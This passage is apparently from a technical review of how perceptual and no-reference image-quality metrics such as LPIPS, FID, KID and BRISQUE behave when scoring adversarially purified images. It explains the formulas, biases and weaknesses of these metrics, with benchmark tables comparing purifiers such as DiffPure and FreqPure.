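They also tested newer metrics. DreamSim combines three large vision models and was tuned on NIGHTS, a set of human judgements about pose, colour, shape and number of objects. *LipSim* (2023) is a version of DreamSim with a provable limit on how much a small L2 perturbation can change the score. Croce and colleagues' own metric uses a CLIP model that they trained to keep its features stable under attack and then tuned on NIGHTS. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

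| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Under direct attack, Robust CLIP still performs well on NIGHTS, but on BAPPS even this metric falls below the 50% expected from guessing. The noise, blur and artefacts in BAPPS are closer to the damage that purifiers cause, so none of these metrics can be relied on to judge fine detail under such an attack.

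*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces LASI, a metric that derives features from each image by solving a weighted least-squares problem instead of using a pretrained network. This removes one known weakness, but the results for SSIM show that a metric without a neural network can also be attacked.

### The Guardians of Image Quality benchmark

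Purifying an image before scoring it can also protect the quality metric from attack. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 defences against 14 attacks: 17 purifiers, seven methods that retrained the metric on attacked images and six that gave a mathematical guarantee. All nine metrics in the benchmark were neural networks that score an image without its original, so it does not test LPIPS, which needs the original. An earlier paper, *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova and colleagues, 2023), had found all 15 metrics it tested susceptible to attack.

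The 2024 version of the benchmark, in which Gushchin and colleagues tested 25 defences on seven metrics, shows that purification can make the metrics agree less with human ratings. On clean photos, the metrics' rankings had a correlation of 0.748 with human ratings, and attacks lowered it to 0.453. DiffPure raised it only to 0.549 on attacked photos and lowered it to 0.566 on clean ones. This is probably because the photos varied in quality to begin with, and DiffPure changed the grain and blur that the metrics were supposed to rate. JPEG compression did much better, with 0.718 on attacked photos and 0.735 on clean ones.

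Mirroring the image worked almost as well as JPEG (0.710), but the correlation fell to 0.356 when the attacker accounted for the mirroring. Gushchin and colleagues concluded that no defence was effective in every scenario.

One evaluation of 17 purifiers measured how well they preserved the photos by adding SSIM to PSNR divided by 40. It used these metrics instead of a learned one such as LPIPS because both are "simple and robust". The attacked photos scored 1.93 and DiffPure's output scored 1.52. None of the purifiers scored higher than the attacked photos, although the scale is unfair to those that flip, crop or rotate the image.

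### Training on the metric

LPIPS is also a common training target. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes the VGG version of LPIPS as a generalisation of the "perceptual loss" widely used to train image-restoration models. If a developer trains a purifier to minimise LPIPS, a low LPIPS score mainly shows that the training worked. A purifier trained on squared error might produce equally good images and still score worse.

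Training a purifier on LPIPS can also exploit the metric's flaws. Kettunen and colleagues' first attack proved that some images with a low LPIPS look nothing like the original, and training on LPIPS searches for low scores in much the same way. They warn that such training is potentially adversarial. When they trained networks to remove noise and enlarge photos, LPIPS sometimes led to strange results with certain network designs, which they never saw with E-LPIPS. The differences were small on average, so a purifier trained on LPIPS isn't necessarily bad.

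The same circularity arises if developers use LPIPS to choose a purifier's settings or to limit the original perturbation. Glaze keeps its changes to an artwork within an LPIPS limit, so a low LPIPS for the protected artwork mostly reflects that limit. DiffPure's diffusion model learns to predict noise, so its LPIPS scores don't have this problem.

A purifier trained on LPIPS needs to be checked with a measure not used in its training, ideally human judgement. Switching from the VGG version of LPIPS to the AlexNet version is a weak check, because perturbations that fool one often fool the other. FID may not be fully independent either, since it also uses features from a pretrained network.

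## What does FID measure when the images are purified copies?

FID measures how far apart two sets of images are, using the averages and spread of features from a neural network. It was designed for image generators, whose pictures have no originals. Purified images have originals, so a researcher can compare them either with those originals or with a separate set of photos. The first comparison gives something close to a fidelity score, and the second tests naturalness. Both results depend on the number of images and on how the software resizes and saves them.

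### From two sets of images to one number

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to score generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. The calculation has four steps:

1. Resize every image to 299 × 299 pixels and pass it through Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify ImageNet photos. Record the 2,048 features at its last pooling layer, each of which gives the average strength of one pattern over the whole image.
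2. For each set of images, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature from image to image and the extent to which features rise and fall together.
3. Treat each set as a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians.

With μ for the means and Σ for the covariance matrices,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

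where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spread. Two identical sets score 0.

The formula comes from a matching problem, which Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Take a single feature and match each value X in the first set with a value Y in the second. If the sets have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the average squared gap is

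E(X − Y)² = (m₁ − m₂)² + s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂

where r is the correlation between the matched values. The matching changes only r. For two Gaussians, matching low values with low and high with high makes r equal to 1, which gives the smallest possible gap:

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose a feature responds to fine texture, and its mean is the same in both sets but its standard deviation is 1 in the clean photos and 0.8 in the purified ones. The distance is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Smoothing can reduce the standard deviation in this way. Grass produces a strong response and sky a weak one, so a purifier that blurs the grass brings the two responses closer together. Smoothing would usually lower the mean as well. If a purifier cut every response by a fifth and the original mean was 2, the mean would fall to 1.6, which would add (2 − 1.6)² = 0.16 to the distance.

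A standard deviation of 1.2, which leftover noise might cause, would also give 0.04. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) points out that FID stays the same when the two sets are swapped, so it doesn't show whether the variance went up or down. A poor FID could mean that the purifier removed too much or too little.

With more than one feature, FID also depends on the correlations between features. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and purification changes neither their means nor their standard deviations. If their correlation falls from 0.6 in the originals to 0 after purification, FID is about 0.21 from this change alone.

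FID depends only on the means and covariances of the images' Inception features. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until these statistics matched those of ImageNet photos. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photos that were not in the reference set scored 58.6. A purifier is unlikely to produce such images by accident, but the test shows that a low FID doesn't guarantee recognisable pictures.

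### Why small sets score badly

The real photos scored 58.6 mainly because there were only 512 of them. Two samples from the same source never have exactly the same means and covariances, and FID can't be negative, so these chance differences raise the score. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proves that FID has no unbiased estimator. In its comparison of CIFAR-10's training and test photos, which should score near 0, FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images.

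The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but 100 images can vary in at most 99 independent directions (its rank is at most 99), so the estimated variance in the other 1,949 is exactly zero. Another 100 photos would vary in a different 99 directions, and FID would count much of that as a difference between the sets. Even with 1,000 images, the estimated variance is zero in more than half the directions. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that a reliable estimate needs far more than 2,048 images.

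Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of images N:

FID(N) ≈ FID(∞) + K / N

Chen's CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The FID between two sets of real photos was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 2.0 with 25,000, so it fell about twelvefold as the sets became 12.5 times larger. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images, and many later papers do the same. An FID from 100 purified images can't be compared with FIDs from 50,000.

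Using the same N for every purifier does not fully solve the problem, because K depends on the images. Suppose that purifier A has a true FID of 6 and a K of 50,000, and purifier B has a true FID of 5 and a K of 80,000. A scores better with 10,000 images (11 against 13), but B scores better with 50,000 (6.6 against 7). Chong and Forsyth saw a reversal like this between two separately trained generators of the same design.

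Their remedy is to compute FID at 15 sample sizes N, fit a straight line to the scores against 1/N, and read off the line's value where 1/N is zero. This worked well with a pool of 50,000 images. It is much less promising with a few hundred, because the estimated covariance matrix then has zero variance in most directions.

Error bars don't show the bias. Bińkowski and colleagues found that repeated FID estimates can agree closely while all being far from the true value.

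### Its own originals, or other photographs?

Suppose first that the reference set is the clean originals of the purified images. A purifier that changed nothing would then score exactly 0, even on 100 images, because both sets would have the same sampling errors.

This paired FID also has an upper limit. A 1990 theorem by Gelbrich, which Wu describes, says that the Gaussian formula never exceeds the average squared gap under any matching of the two sets. One possible matching puts each purified image x̂ᵢ with its own original xᵢ. So, if f(x) stands for an image's Inception features and the covariances are averages over the n images,

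paired FID ≤ (1/n) · Σ ‖f(x̂ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)‖²

The right-hand side is a fidelity score, similar to LPIPS but with a different network. If a purifier barely changes each image's features, its paired FID must be low.

A low paired FID doesn't prove that the purifier preserved each image, because FID doesn't depend on which purified image came from which original. If a purifier returned the original photos unchanged but swapped their names so that none matched, FID would still be 0.

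Paired FID picks up a change that affects all the images in the same way, as smoothing does, but it can miss most of the random variation in how a purifier redraws individual images. For example, suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1. If the purifier shifts it up or down at random in each image, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared change is 0.25. The feature's new standard deviation is √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so FID is only about 0.014. If the purifier instead moves every value a fifth of the way towards the mean, the average squared change and FID are both 0.04.

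This difference is smaller when there are few images. A hundred images are so spread out across 2,048 features that random changes to different images rarely offset each other, which should bring FID closer to its upper limit. So a paired FID on 100 images is more like a fidelity score than one on 50,000, but the two values still aren't comparable.

A high PSNR doesn't guarantee a low paired FID. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, saved face photos as JPEGs at quality 75 and compared them with the uncompressed versions. The PSNR was at least 39 dB and the pictures looked the same, but the FID was 21. StyleGAN2, a network that generates faces, scored about 3 against real photos. JPEG compression makes the same kind of change to every image, so the changes don't cancel out across the set.

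The alternative is to compare the purified images with a separate set of natural photographs. The best realistic score is then above 0, because even untouched photos differ from other photos. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's validation photos score 1.68 against its training photos. A purifier's score therefore means little without the clean originals' score against the same reference set. If the originals score 20 and the purified images score 22, purification added 2 points, and the other 20 come from the sample size and the choice of photos.

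Purified images that score a lower FID than the originals are not necessarily more natural. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or less on ImageNet, better than the real validation photos, yet Yang and colleagues say the generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

The separate photographs also have to show similar subjects to the purified images. Purified paintings would score badly against ordinary photos even if the purifier had done nothing to them. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026, not the Lee and Kim who tested DiffPure) gives an idea of how large such effects can be. It compares pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion with COCO photos and splits the resulting FID of 14.6 into contributions from different directions among the features. One direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, accounts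 for 24% of the total. If the test photos showed simpler scenes than the reference photos, the difference could hide a purifier's much smaller effect.

Lee and Kim (2026) also found a direction, linked to brightness, weather and whether a scene was indoors, along which the generated pictures had only 0.56 times the variance of the photos. The variance was lower because the generated pictures covered a narrower range of scenes, not because they had been smoothed. Paired sets are supposed to show the same scenes, so a loss of variance is more likely to come from the purifier.

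| | Compared with their own originals | Compared with other natural photos |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the purifier changes nothing | 0 | The clean originals' own score, above 0 |
| Main question | Did purification alter the set? | Does the set resemble natural photos? |
| Effect of using few images | Closer to the average change per image | Large upward bias |
| Effect of unusual subjects | Mostly cancels out | Can dominate the score |
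| Images swapped within the set | No effect | No effect |

Heusel and colleagues' test of FID falls between the two designs. They added noise, blur, black rectangles and other damage to 50,000 celebrity portraits and compared the results with the entire collection, which included the undamaged originals. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage got worse. This is good evidence that FID can rank amounts of the same damage, but it doesn't show that FID can fairly compare a purifier that blurs with one that leaves noise.

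A paper that reports an FID for purified images without naming the reference set doesn't tell the reader which of these things the score measures. The choice of reference set can reverse a conclusion. If the originals contain faint compression marks and a purifier removes them, the score against the originals gets worse, but the score against uncompressed photos may improve.

### Resizing and file formats

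Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so FID software has to resize almost everything. Good resizing software smooths a large image before shrinking it, because otherwise fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns. Parmar and colleagues found that the standard PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID did not do this properly. They shrank the same 1,024-pixel face photos with different software and compared the results with a properly smoothed version:

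| Resizing method | FID against the same photos, resized well | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, with proper smoothing | 0.64 | 45.7 |
| TensorFlow's bilinear | 4.34 | 37.7 |
| PyTorch's bilinear | 4.36 | 37.7 |
| Nearest pixel, no smoothing | 7.43 | 35.2 |

Inconsistent resizing can easily distort FID in a purification experiment. Suppose a purifier works on images 256 pixels wide, while the clean originals are still at full size. The two sets are then resized differently to reach 299 pixels, and the effect on FID looks like damage from purification. The researcher should shrink the originals to the purifier's input size, using the same software, before computing FID.

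Treating both sets alike makes the comparison fairer, but FID still depends on the software used to resize the images. For the same StyleGAN2 pictures in the style of museum portraits, FID was 65.3 when Parmar and colleagues resized both sets properly and 57.5 when they used PyTorch's method for both. They released a standard implementation, clean-fid, to remove such differences between papers.

File formats can also make an FID score look better than it should. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photos of churches. Its FID was 4.00 when they saved its pictures losslessly and 3.48 when they saved them as JPEGs at quality 87. Compression discarded information, but it improved the score by giving the generated pictures some of the same JPEG artifacts as the reference photos.

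The same trick might work for a purifier if its reference photos are JPEGs and its denoising removes traces of compression. This effect also complicates scoring when JPEG compression is itself the purifier. Its compression artifacts worsen the score when the reference images are uncompressed originals, but may improve it when they are JPEG photos. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, by contrast, changed FID by less than 0.01.

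### Features from an ImageNet classifier

FID uses features from Inception-v3, which was trained to sort photos into ImageNet's classes, so it gives weight to whatever helps with that task. *BRICS*, a 2023 paper on image representations, warns that FID can improve substantially without the pictures getting better, if distortions align with the features of ImageNet classes. *BRICS* therefore reports a second Fréchet distance, computed from CLIP features.

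FID may also share LPIPS's weakness on attacked images, because a perturbation that misleads one ImageNet classifier can disrupt Inception's features too. Part of any improvement in FID after purification could then come from removing an invisible perturbation.

Better pictures can also have a worse FID. When Lee and Kim (2026) gave Stable Diffusion more denoising steps, its pictures scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, but FID rose. Two thirds of the rise lay along the direction from cluttered to simple scenes, because the extra steps moved the pictures further towards single subjects. A purifier could similarly change what the images show, and FID alone would not distinguish that from a change in how clean they look.

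### KID, CMMD and newer distances

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to avoid FID's bias. It keeps the Inception features but doesn't fit a Gaussian. Instead, it measures the similarity of two images with feature lists x and y as

k(x, y) = (x · y / 2048 + 1)³

KID then adds the average similarity between different images in the first set to the same average for the second set, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, so the expected result is 0. On CIFAR-10's training and test photos, KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images. The cube in the similarity formula also makes KID sensitive to skewness, which FID ignores.

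KID is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the two sets are independent, and purified images are not independent of their originals. The comparison between sets includes each image paired with its purified copy, while the comparisons within sets leave out each image's similarity to itself, so unchanged copies would score slightly below 0. The error shrinks as the sets grow, so it matters most for the small sets where KID would otherwise be most useful. A separate reference set removes this problem, although 100 images can still give a noisy estimate.

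KID also keeps FID's dependence on Inception. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on scoring generated medical images, describes CMMD as an alternative that uses CLIP's features instead and compares them with a Gaussian similarity function. Its estimate is unbiased. In tests by CMMD's inventors, FID sometimes contradicted human raters and improved when the images were distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, as *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) notes, so its features cover far more than ImageNet's classes.

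CMMD also has a weakness on purified images because it uses CLIP, which attacks often target, including those in the tests by Fu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. If an attack targets CLIP, a perturbation that survives purification could raise CMMD sharply without affecting how natural the images look. CMMD would then help show that the attack had survived, but it would be a poor measure of naturalness. To measure naturalness, the metric should use a different network from the one under attack.

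Another option is to keep the Fréchet formula but switch to DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without labels. This reduces the dependence on ImageNet's classes but doesn't remove the effect of subject matter. When Lee and Kim (2026) repeated their analysis with DINOv2, the direction from cluttered to simple scenes still accounted for the largest share of the distance, 14%. The bias from small sets also remains, since the Fréchet formula still needs a covariance matrix.

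Chen's ZID instead combines several measures of similarity within each set. It gives a score, a test of whether the difference could be due to chance, and, where possible, a label for whether the variance is too low or too high. With only 512 images in each set, ZID was 17.2 for the noise images that had scored well on FID and 0.86 for the real photos. The label could be especially useful for purification, where low variance would point to smoothing and high variance to leftover noise. But Chen tested ZID on generators and artificial changes to features, so its value for purifiers is a reasonable guess.

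Using several networks reduces the influence of any one network's quirks on the result. Yang and colleagues compute the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces, divide each by the distance for real validation photos, and average the ratios. Real photos score 1 by definition. A generator they trained directly to reduce Fréchet distances scored 1.89, which is still clearly worse than real photos, although many generators score better than real photos on FID alone.

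The same ratio would work for purified images if their clean originals replaced the validation photos. A value near 1 would mean the purified images were about as close to the reference photos as the originals were.

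## What does BRISQUE measure, and what does a low score show?

BRISQUE scores a single image by checking whether brightness varies from pixel to pixel as it does in ordinary photographs. A low score means that these statistics resemble those of photos that people rated highly. It doesn't show that the picture has kept its content, because BRISQUE doesn't use the original. The scores also may not match human ratings of purified images. BRISQUE was trained on older kinds of damage, such as blur and compression, and in one large recent test its scores were almost unrelated to people's ratings of images from diffusion models.

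### From pixels to a score

Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, calculate BRISQUE in five steps:

1. Take the brightness I of each pixel, subtract the local average μ and divide by the local contrast σ (the standard deviation), both measured in a 7 × 7 window around the pixel:

   Î = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

When BRISQUE normalises the pixel values, it adds 1 to the divisor to prevent division by zero in flat areas. It then fits a generalised Gaussian curve to the histogram of the normalised values and records the curve's shape and variance. Next, it multiplies each normalised value by that of its neighbour in four directions (across, down and along both diagonals). It fits a curve that can be asymmetric to each of the four sets of products, and records the curve's shape, mean and spread on either side. This gives 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 features.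 BRISQUE repeats the process with the image at half its size, for 36 features in all, and a regression trained on human ratings turns these into the score.

The height of a generalised Gaussian at x is proportional to

exp(−(|x| / β)^α)

where α sets the shape and β the width. With α = 2 this is the ordinary bell curve. With α = 1 it is a Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

*On the Space-Time Statistics of Motion Pictures* (2021) shows that subtracting the local average from a clean photograph gives a histogram with a tall peak and long tails. Dividing the result by local contrast puts smooth areas and strong edges on a similar scale and makes the histogram nearly Gaussian.

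The products in step 3 capture how neighbouring pixels vary together. In most photos, a pixel brighter than its surroundings has neighbours that are brighter too, so positive products are more common than negative ones. In Mittal and colleagues' tests, features from the products alone predicted human ratings better than features from the single values alone, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.83. Using both together gave 0.94.

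The ratings came from the LIVE database, which holds 779 damaged copies of 29 photos. A higher rating means worse damage, so a lower BRISQUE score is better. The regression's output has no fixed limits, so scores can be negative.

### How damage changes the features

Suppose that brightness within a window varies because of gradual shading, with a standard deviation of 8, and fine detail, with a standard deviation of 6. The local contrast is √(8² + 6²) = 10. Subtracting the local average removes most of the shading, so a typical normalised value is about 6 / (10 + 1) = 0.55. The table shows the effect of changing the fine detail while keeping the shading fixed.

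| Change | Fine detail | Local contrast | Typical normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Blur that halves the detail | 3 | 8.5 | 0.31 |
| Added noise with a standard deviation of 8 | 10 | 12.8 | 0.72 |
| Sharpening that doubles the detail | 12 | 14.4 | 0.78 |

Blur narrows the histogram and changes its shape, because most values bunch up near zero while strong edges still produce large ones. Mittal and colleagues found that blurred photos have a more Laplacian histogram, which means a lower α. Blur also makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so more of the products of neighbouring values are positive.

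Noise widens the histogram. It also thins the tails, which raises α. The signs of neighbouring values become almost random, so their products spread more evenly around zero.

Mittal and colleagues did not test sharpening, but the formula implies that it also widens the histogram. Sharpening should usually raise α, because it moves faint detail away from zero. Unlike noise, it keeps the sign of most values, so it should change the products less.

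JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine variation inside each one. This pushes many values towards zero, as blur does. Brightness often changes by a small step at the edge between two blocks. The top and bottom of the fraction both grow with the step, so even a modest step gives the pixels on either side values of roughly +0.7 and −0.7 (ignoring the added 1). JPEG compression therefore usually produces a peaked histogram with a low α and some negative products across the block edges.

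A faint perturbation can greatly change BRISQUE's normalised values in flat areas. On a perfectly flat sky, every normalised value is 0. If an attack moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels, the values become about ±8/9, or ±0.89. Even a single-level change would give about ±0.5. On grass with a local contrast of 20, the same attack barely changes the values. SSIM is also sensitive to perturbations in flat areas.

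Different kinds of damage can also have opposite effects on BRISQUE's features. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the blurred patch in the table brings its typical value back to 0.53, almost its value before blurring. The other features would not all recover, but a purifier that smooths an image and leaves some grain could score better than one that only smooths it.

Readers can learn more about the damage to an image from BRISQUE's 36 features than from the final score. Mittal and colleagues used the features to identify which of five kinds of damage an image had, and they were right 89% of the time overall, 97% for blur and 100% for noise. If researchers published the features alongside the score, readers could more easily tell smoothing from leftover noise.

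### What BRISQUE leaves out

BRISQUE's features summarise histograms, so they hold almost no information about what is where in an image. Mirroring an image leaves the across and down products unchanged and only swaps the two diagonals. Cutting a photo into large pieces and rearranging them would change little except at the seams. Sharp photos of two different people can score the same, and a purifier that turned a dog into a convincing cat, or returned an unrelated photograph, could score perfectly. Like SSIM, BRISQUE can miss colour changes, because its features use only brightness.

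Clean images don't all score the same, either. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) scored two animation-style pictures without visible noise, and got −3.18 for one and 41.1 for the other. As with FID, a purified image's score therefore needs to be compared with its clean original's score.

Small images are another problem. At half size, a CIFAR-10 image has only 256 pixels, which is very few for fitting five curves. Enlarging the image first doesn't help, because it makes neighbouring pixels similar, much as blurring does.

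### Trained on five kinds of damage

The LIVE photos had five kinds of damage: JPEG compression, JPEG 2000 compression, noise, blur and simulated transmission errors. Mittal and colleagues trained BRISQUE on 80% of the database and tested it on the rest, with no photo in both parts, and repeated this 1,000 times. BRISQUE's median correlation with human ratings was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for SSIM and 0.86 for PSNR, even though BRISQUE doesn't use the original image and the other two do.

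But the test images had the same five kinds of damage as the training images. Mittal and colleagues also tested BRISQUE on TID2008, a database with 17 kinds of damage, but used only the four that BRISQUE had been trained on. The correlation was 0.90, about the same as SSIM's. They concluded that BRISQUE could replace SSIM "to the extent distortions can be trained on". The distortions BRISQUE was trained on do not include texture redrawn by a diffusion purifier.

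### NIQE and newer metrics

NIQE, which Mittal helped to develop a year later, avoids the training problem by using no human ratings. It computes similar features from undamaged photos and records their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. An image with features f then gets a score based on its distance from them. *VCR* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photos, gives a simplified form:

NIQE = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

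The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little among clean photos. Like FID, NIQE compares means and covariances, but it uses hand-designed features and can score a single image. It does not account for what the image depicts, and neither does BRISQUE.

Zhang, Zhang and Bovik argue in *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator* that metrics trained on ratings often generalise poorly, and that metrics trained without ratings have more potential. Their metric, IL-NIQE, adds more features to NIQE.

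Most newer metrics use large neural networks trained on many more ratings than BRISQUE was. MUSIQ processes an image at several sizes, and Q-Align uses a vision-language model to assign quality levels such as "good" or "poor".

### Tests on AI-generated images

The most relevant large test concerns super-resolution, which enlarges an image and fills in the missing detail. For *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected at least 13 ratings for each of 14,000 enlarged images. Ten of the 14 enlargement methods used diffusion or closely related models. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the ratings, with signs set so that 1 means perfect agreement.

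| Metric | Other methods | Diffusion methods |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| NIQE | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| IL-NIQE | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| MUSIQ | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Q-Align | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| SSIM | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

BRISQUE's agreement with human ratings was far below its 0.94 on LIVE for non-diffusion methods, and no better than chance for diffusion methods. Almost every metric did worse on diffusion images, perhaps because people's ratings of them are harder to predict, but the other metrics in the table that use ratings or a reference image kept some agreement. Even SSIM, which compares each image with the original, did better than BRISQUE, although the raters never saw the original. NIQE and IL-NIQE, which don't use human ratings, did no better than BRISQUE here.

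An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion. *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (2025) tested about 20 no-reference metrics against people's choices between pairs of enlarged images, and neither BRISQUE nor NIQE ranked in the top seven.

Super-resolution is a different task from purification, but diffusion purifiers also replace lost detail with plausible new detail. The evidence from super-resolution is therefore reason enough to doubt BRISQUE's rankings of diffusion purifiers until someone tests those rankings against human ratings.

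BRISQUE can improve as a picture gets visibly worse. Tang and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro, an image editor from Google, to copy an image exactly, then fed each copy back in. In one example, BRISQUE improved from 34.1 for the clean image to −9.8 after 20 copies, though noise had badly damaged the picture by then. For 12 images, they checked whether each metric scored the 5th, 10th and 20th copies as worse than the first. None of 21 metrics, including BRISQUE, NIQE and Q-Align, passed every time. Two newer metrics based on vision-language models, RALI and VisualQuality-R1, passed every time.

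Repeated copying can make BRISQUE scores better or worse. In *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026) repeated the copying test on 20 underwater photos. After 50 copies by the same editor, the BRISQUE score had worsened on average, as it should. It improved in three other series, made with a different editor or a request for enhancement, even though the measured noise grew in all of them.

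Singh and colleagues also tested how easily simple edits could improve a score. They sharpened unprocessed underwater photos and increased their colour saturation, then compared their scores with those of the enhanced versions people had liked best. The simple edit scored better on BRISQUE in 36 to 60% of scenes, depending on the dataset, and on NIQE in 43 to 45%. Nobody asked people to compare these pairs, so the edit may sometimes have looked better. Still, a purifier's developer could probably improve BRISQUE scores on soft images by adding a sharpening step, without recovering any lost detail.

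Small changes to an image can also distort the scores of newer metrics. Singh and colleagues attacked five learned metrics by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. In each of the 150 scenes, all five metrics then gave the attacked raw photo a better score than the enhancement people had liked best. As with LPIPS, an attack aimed at a classifier would probably distort these scores less than one aimed at the metrics.

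### When a high BRISQUE counts as success

Researchers who protect photos from imitation want the imitations to have a high BRISQUE score. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced AntiPure, a protective perturbation designed to survive purification, in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They purified protected portraits, trained DreamBooth on them and scored the new portraits it generated. They counted a high BRISQUE on these new portraits as successful protection, along with a high FID and a low identity score, which measures how closely the generated face matches the real person.

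The table compares AntiPure with an older protection, Anti-DreamBooth, after different amounts of purification.

| Protection | Purification steps | FID | Identity score | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.4 | 0.694 | 15.9 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 10 | 124.6 | 0.602 | 32.7 |
| AntiPure | 10 | 54.5 | 0.636 | 40.3 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 40 | 77.3 | 0.639 | 30.3 |
| AntiPure | 40 | 78.2 | 0.599 | 47.5 |

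After 10 steps, Anti-DreamBooth protected images better according to FID and the identity score, but AntiPure did better on BRISQUE. This may be because AntiPure is designed to strengthen fine detail in a regular grid, a kind of pattern BRISQUE's features can detect. The person may still be recognisable despite this pattern, so the identity score is more relevant for someone worried about a stolen likeness.

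The unprotected photos in this comparison had not been purified, so purification itself could account for some of the rise from 15.9. Unprotected photos put through the same purifier would be a fairer baseline. BRISQUE's errors on generated images also affect the reversed reading, in which a high score means the protection worked. If noise can lower the score of a ruined picture, a protection that ruined the forger's portraits could look like a failure.

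## Where do the five metrics disagree on the same images?

The five metrics often rank different purifiers first. Sun and colleagues scored four purifiers on all five metrics, using the same portraits each time, and no purifier scored best on every metric under any of the eight protections. Among the three purifiers built on diffusion models, FreqPure had the best PSNR under all eight protections and the worst LPIPS under seven. The study gives scores and a few example pictures, so most explanations for these differences have to be inferred from how the metrics and purifiers work.

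### The experiment

Sun and colleagues took the first 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and protected them with eight published tools. Anti-Forgery, DF-RAP, FaceShield and FaceLock are meant to spoil edits of a photo. They tested the other four, AdvDM(−), Mist, PhotoGuard and Silencer-I, as protection against software that turns a portrait into a talking video.

They then ran four purifiers, including DiffPure, on the protected portraits. The diffusion models DiffPure normally uses handle images only 256 pixels wide, so Zhao, Duan and colleagues extended it to larger images in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023). Their purifier, GridPure, cuts the image into overlapping tiles, adds a little noise to each tile, denoises it, and averages the overlaps. It then blends the result with the image it started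 from and repeats the process several times.

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqPure. The method treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the overall light and shade to fine ones that carry texture. At every denoising step, it gives the broad waves the same strength they have in the attacked image and keeps them close to their positions there. The diffusion model supplies the fine waves.

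The fourth purifier, TIP-RSR, is Sun and colleagues' own method and does not use diffusion. It compresses the portrait as a JPEG, halves its resolution and rebuilds the face with GFPGAN, a face-restoration network. It then mixes in 20% of the protected image. For the background, it enlarges the protected image with ESRGAN, a general upscaler, and shrinks it again.

The table shows the results for Anti-Forgery, with arrows pointing towards the better score.

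| Purifier | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FID ↓ | BRISQUE ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 28.22 | 0.788 | 0.243 | 45.1 | 11.9 |
| GridPure | 26.26 | 0.830 | 0.226 | 63.9 | 32.8 |
| FreqPure | 28.99 | 0.820 | 0.278 | 80.1 | 47.5 |
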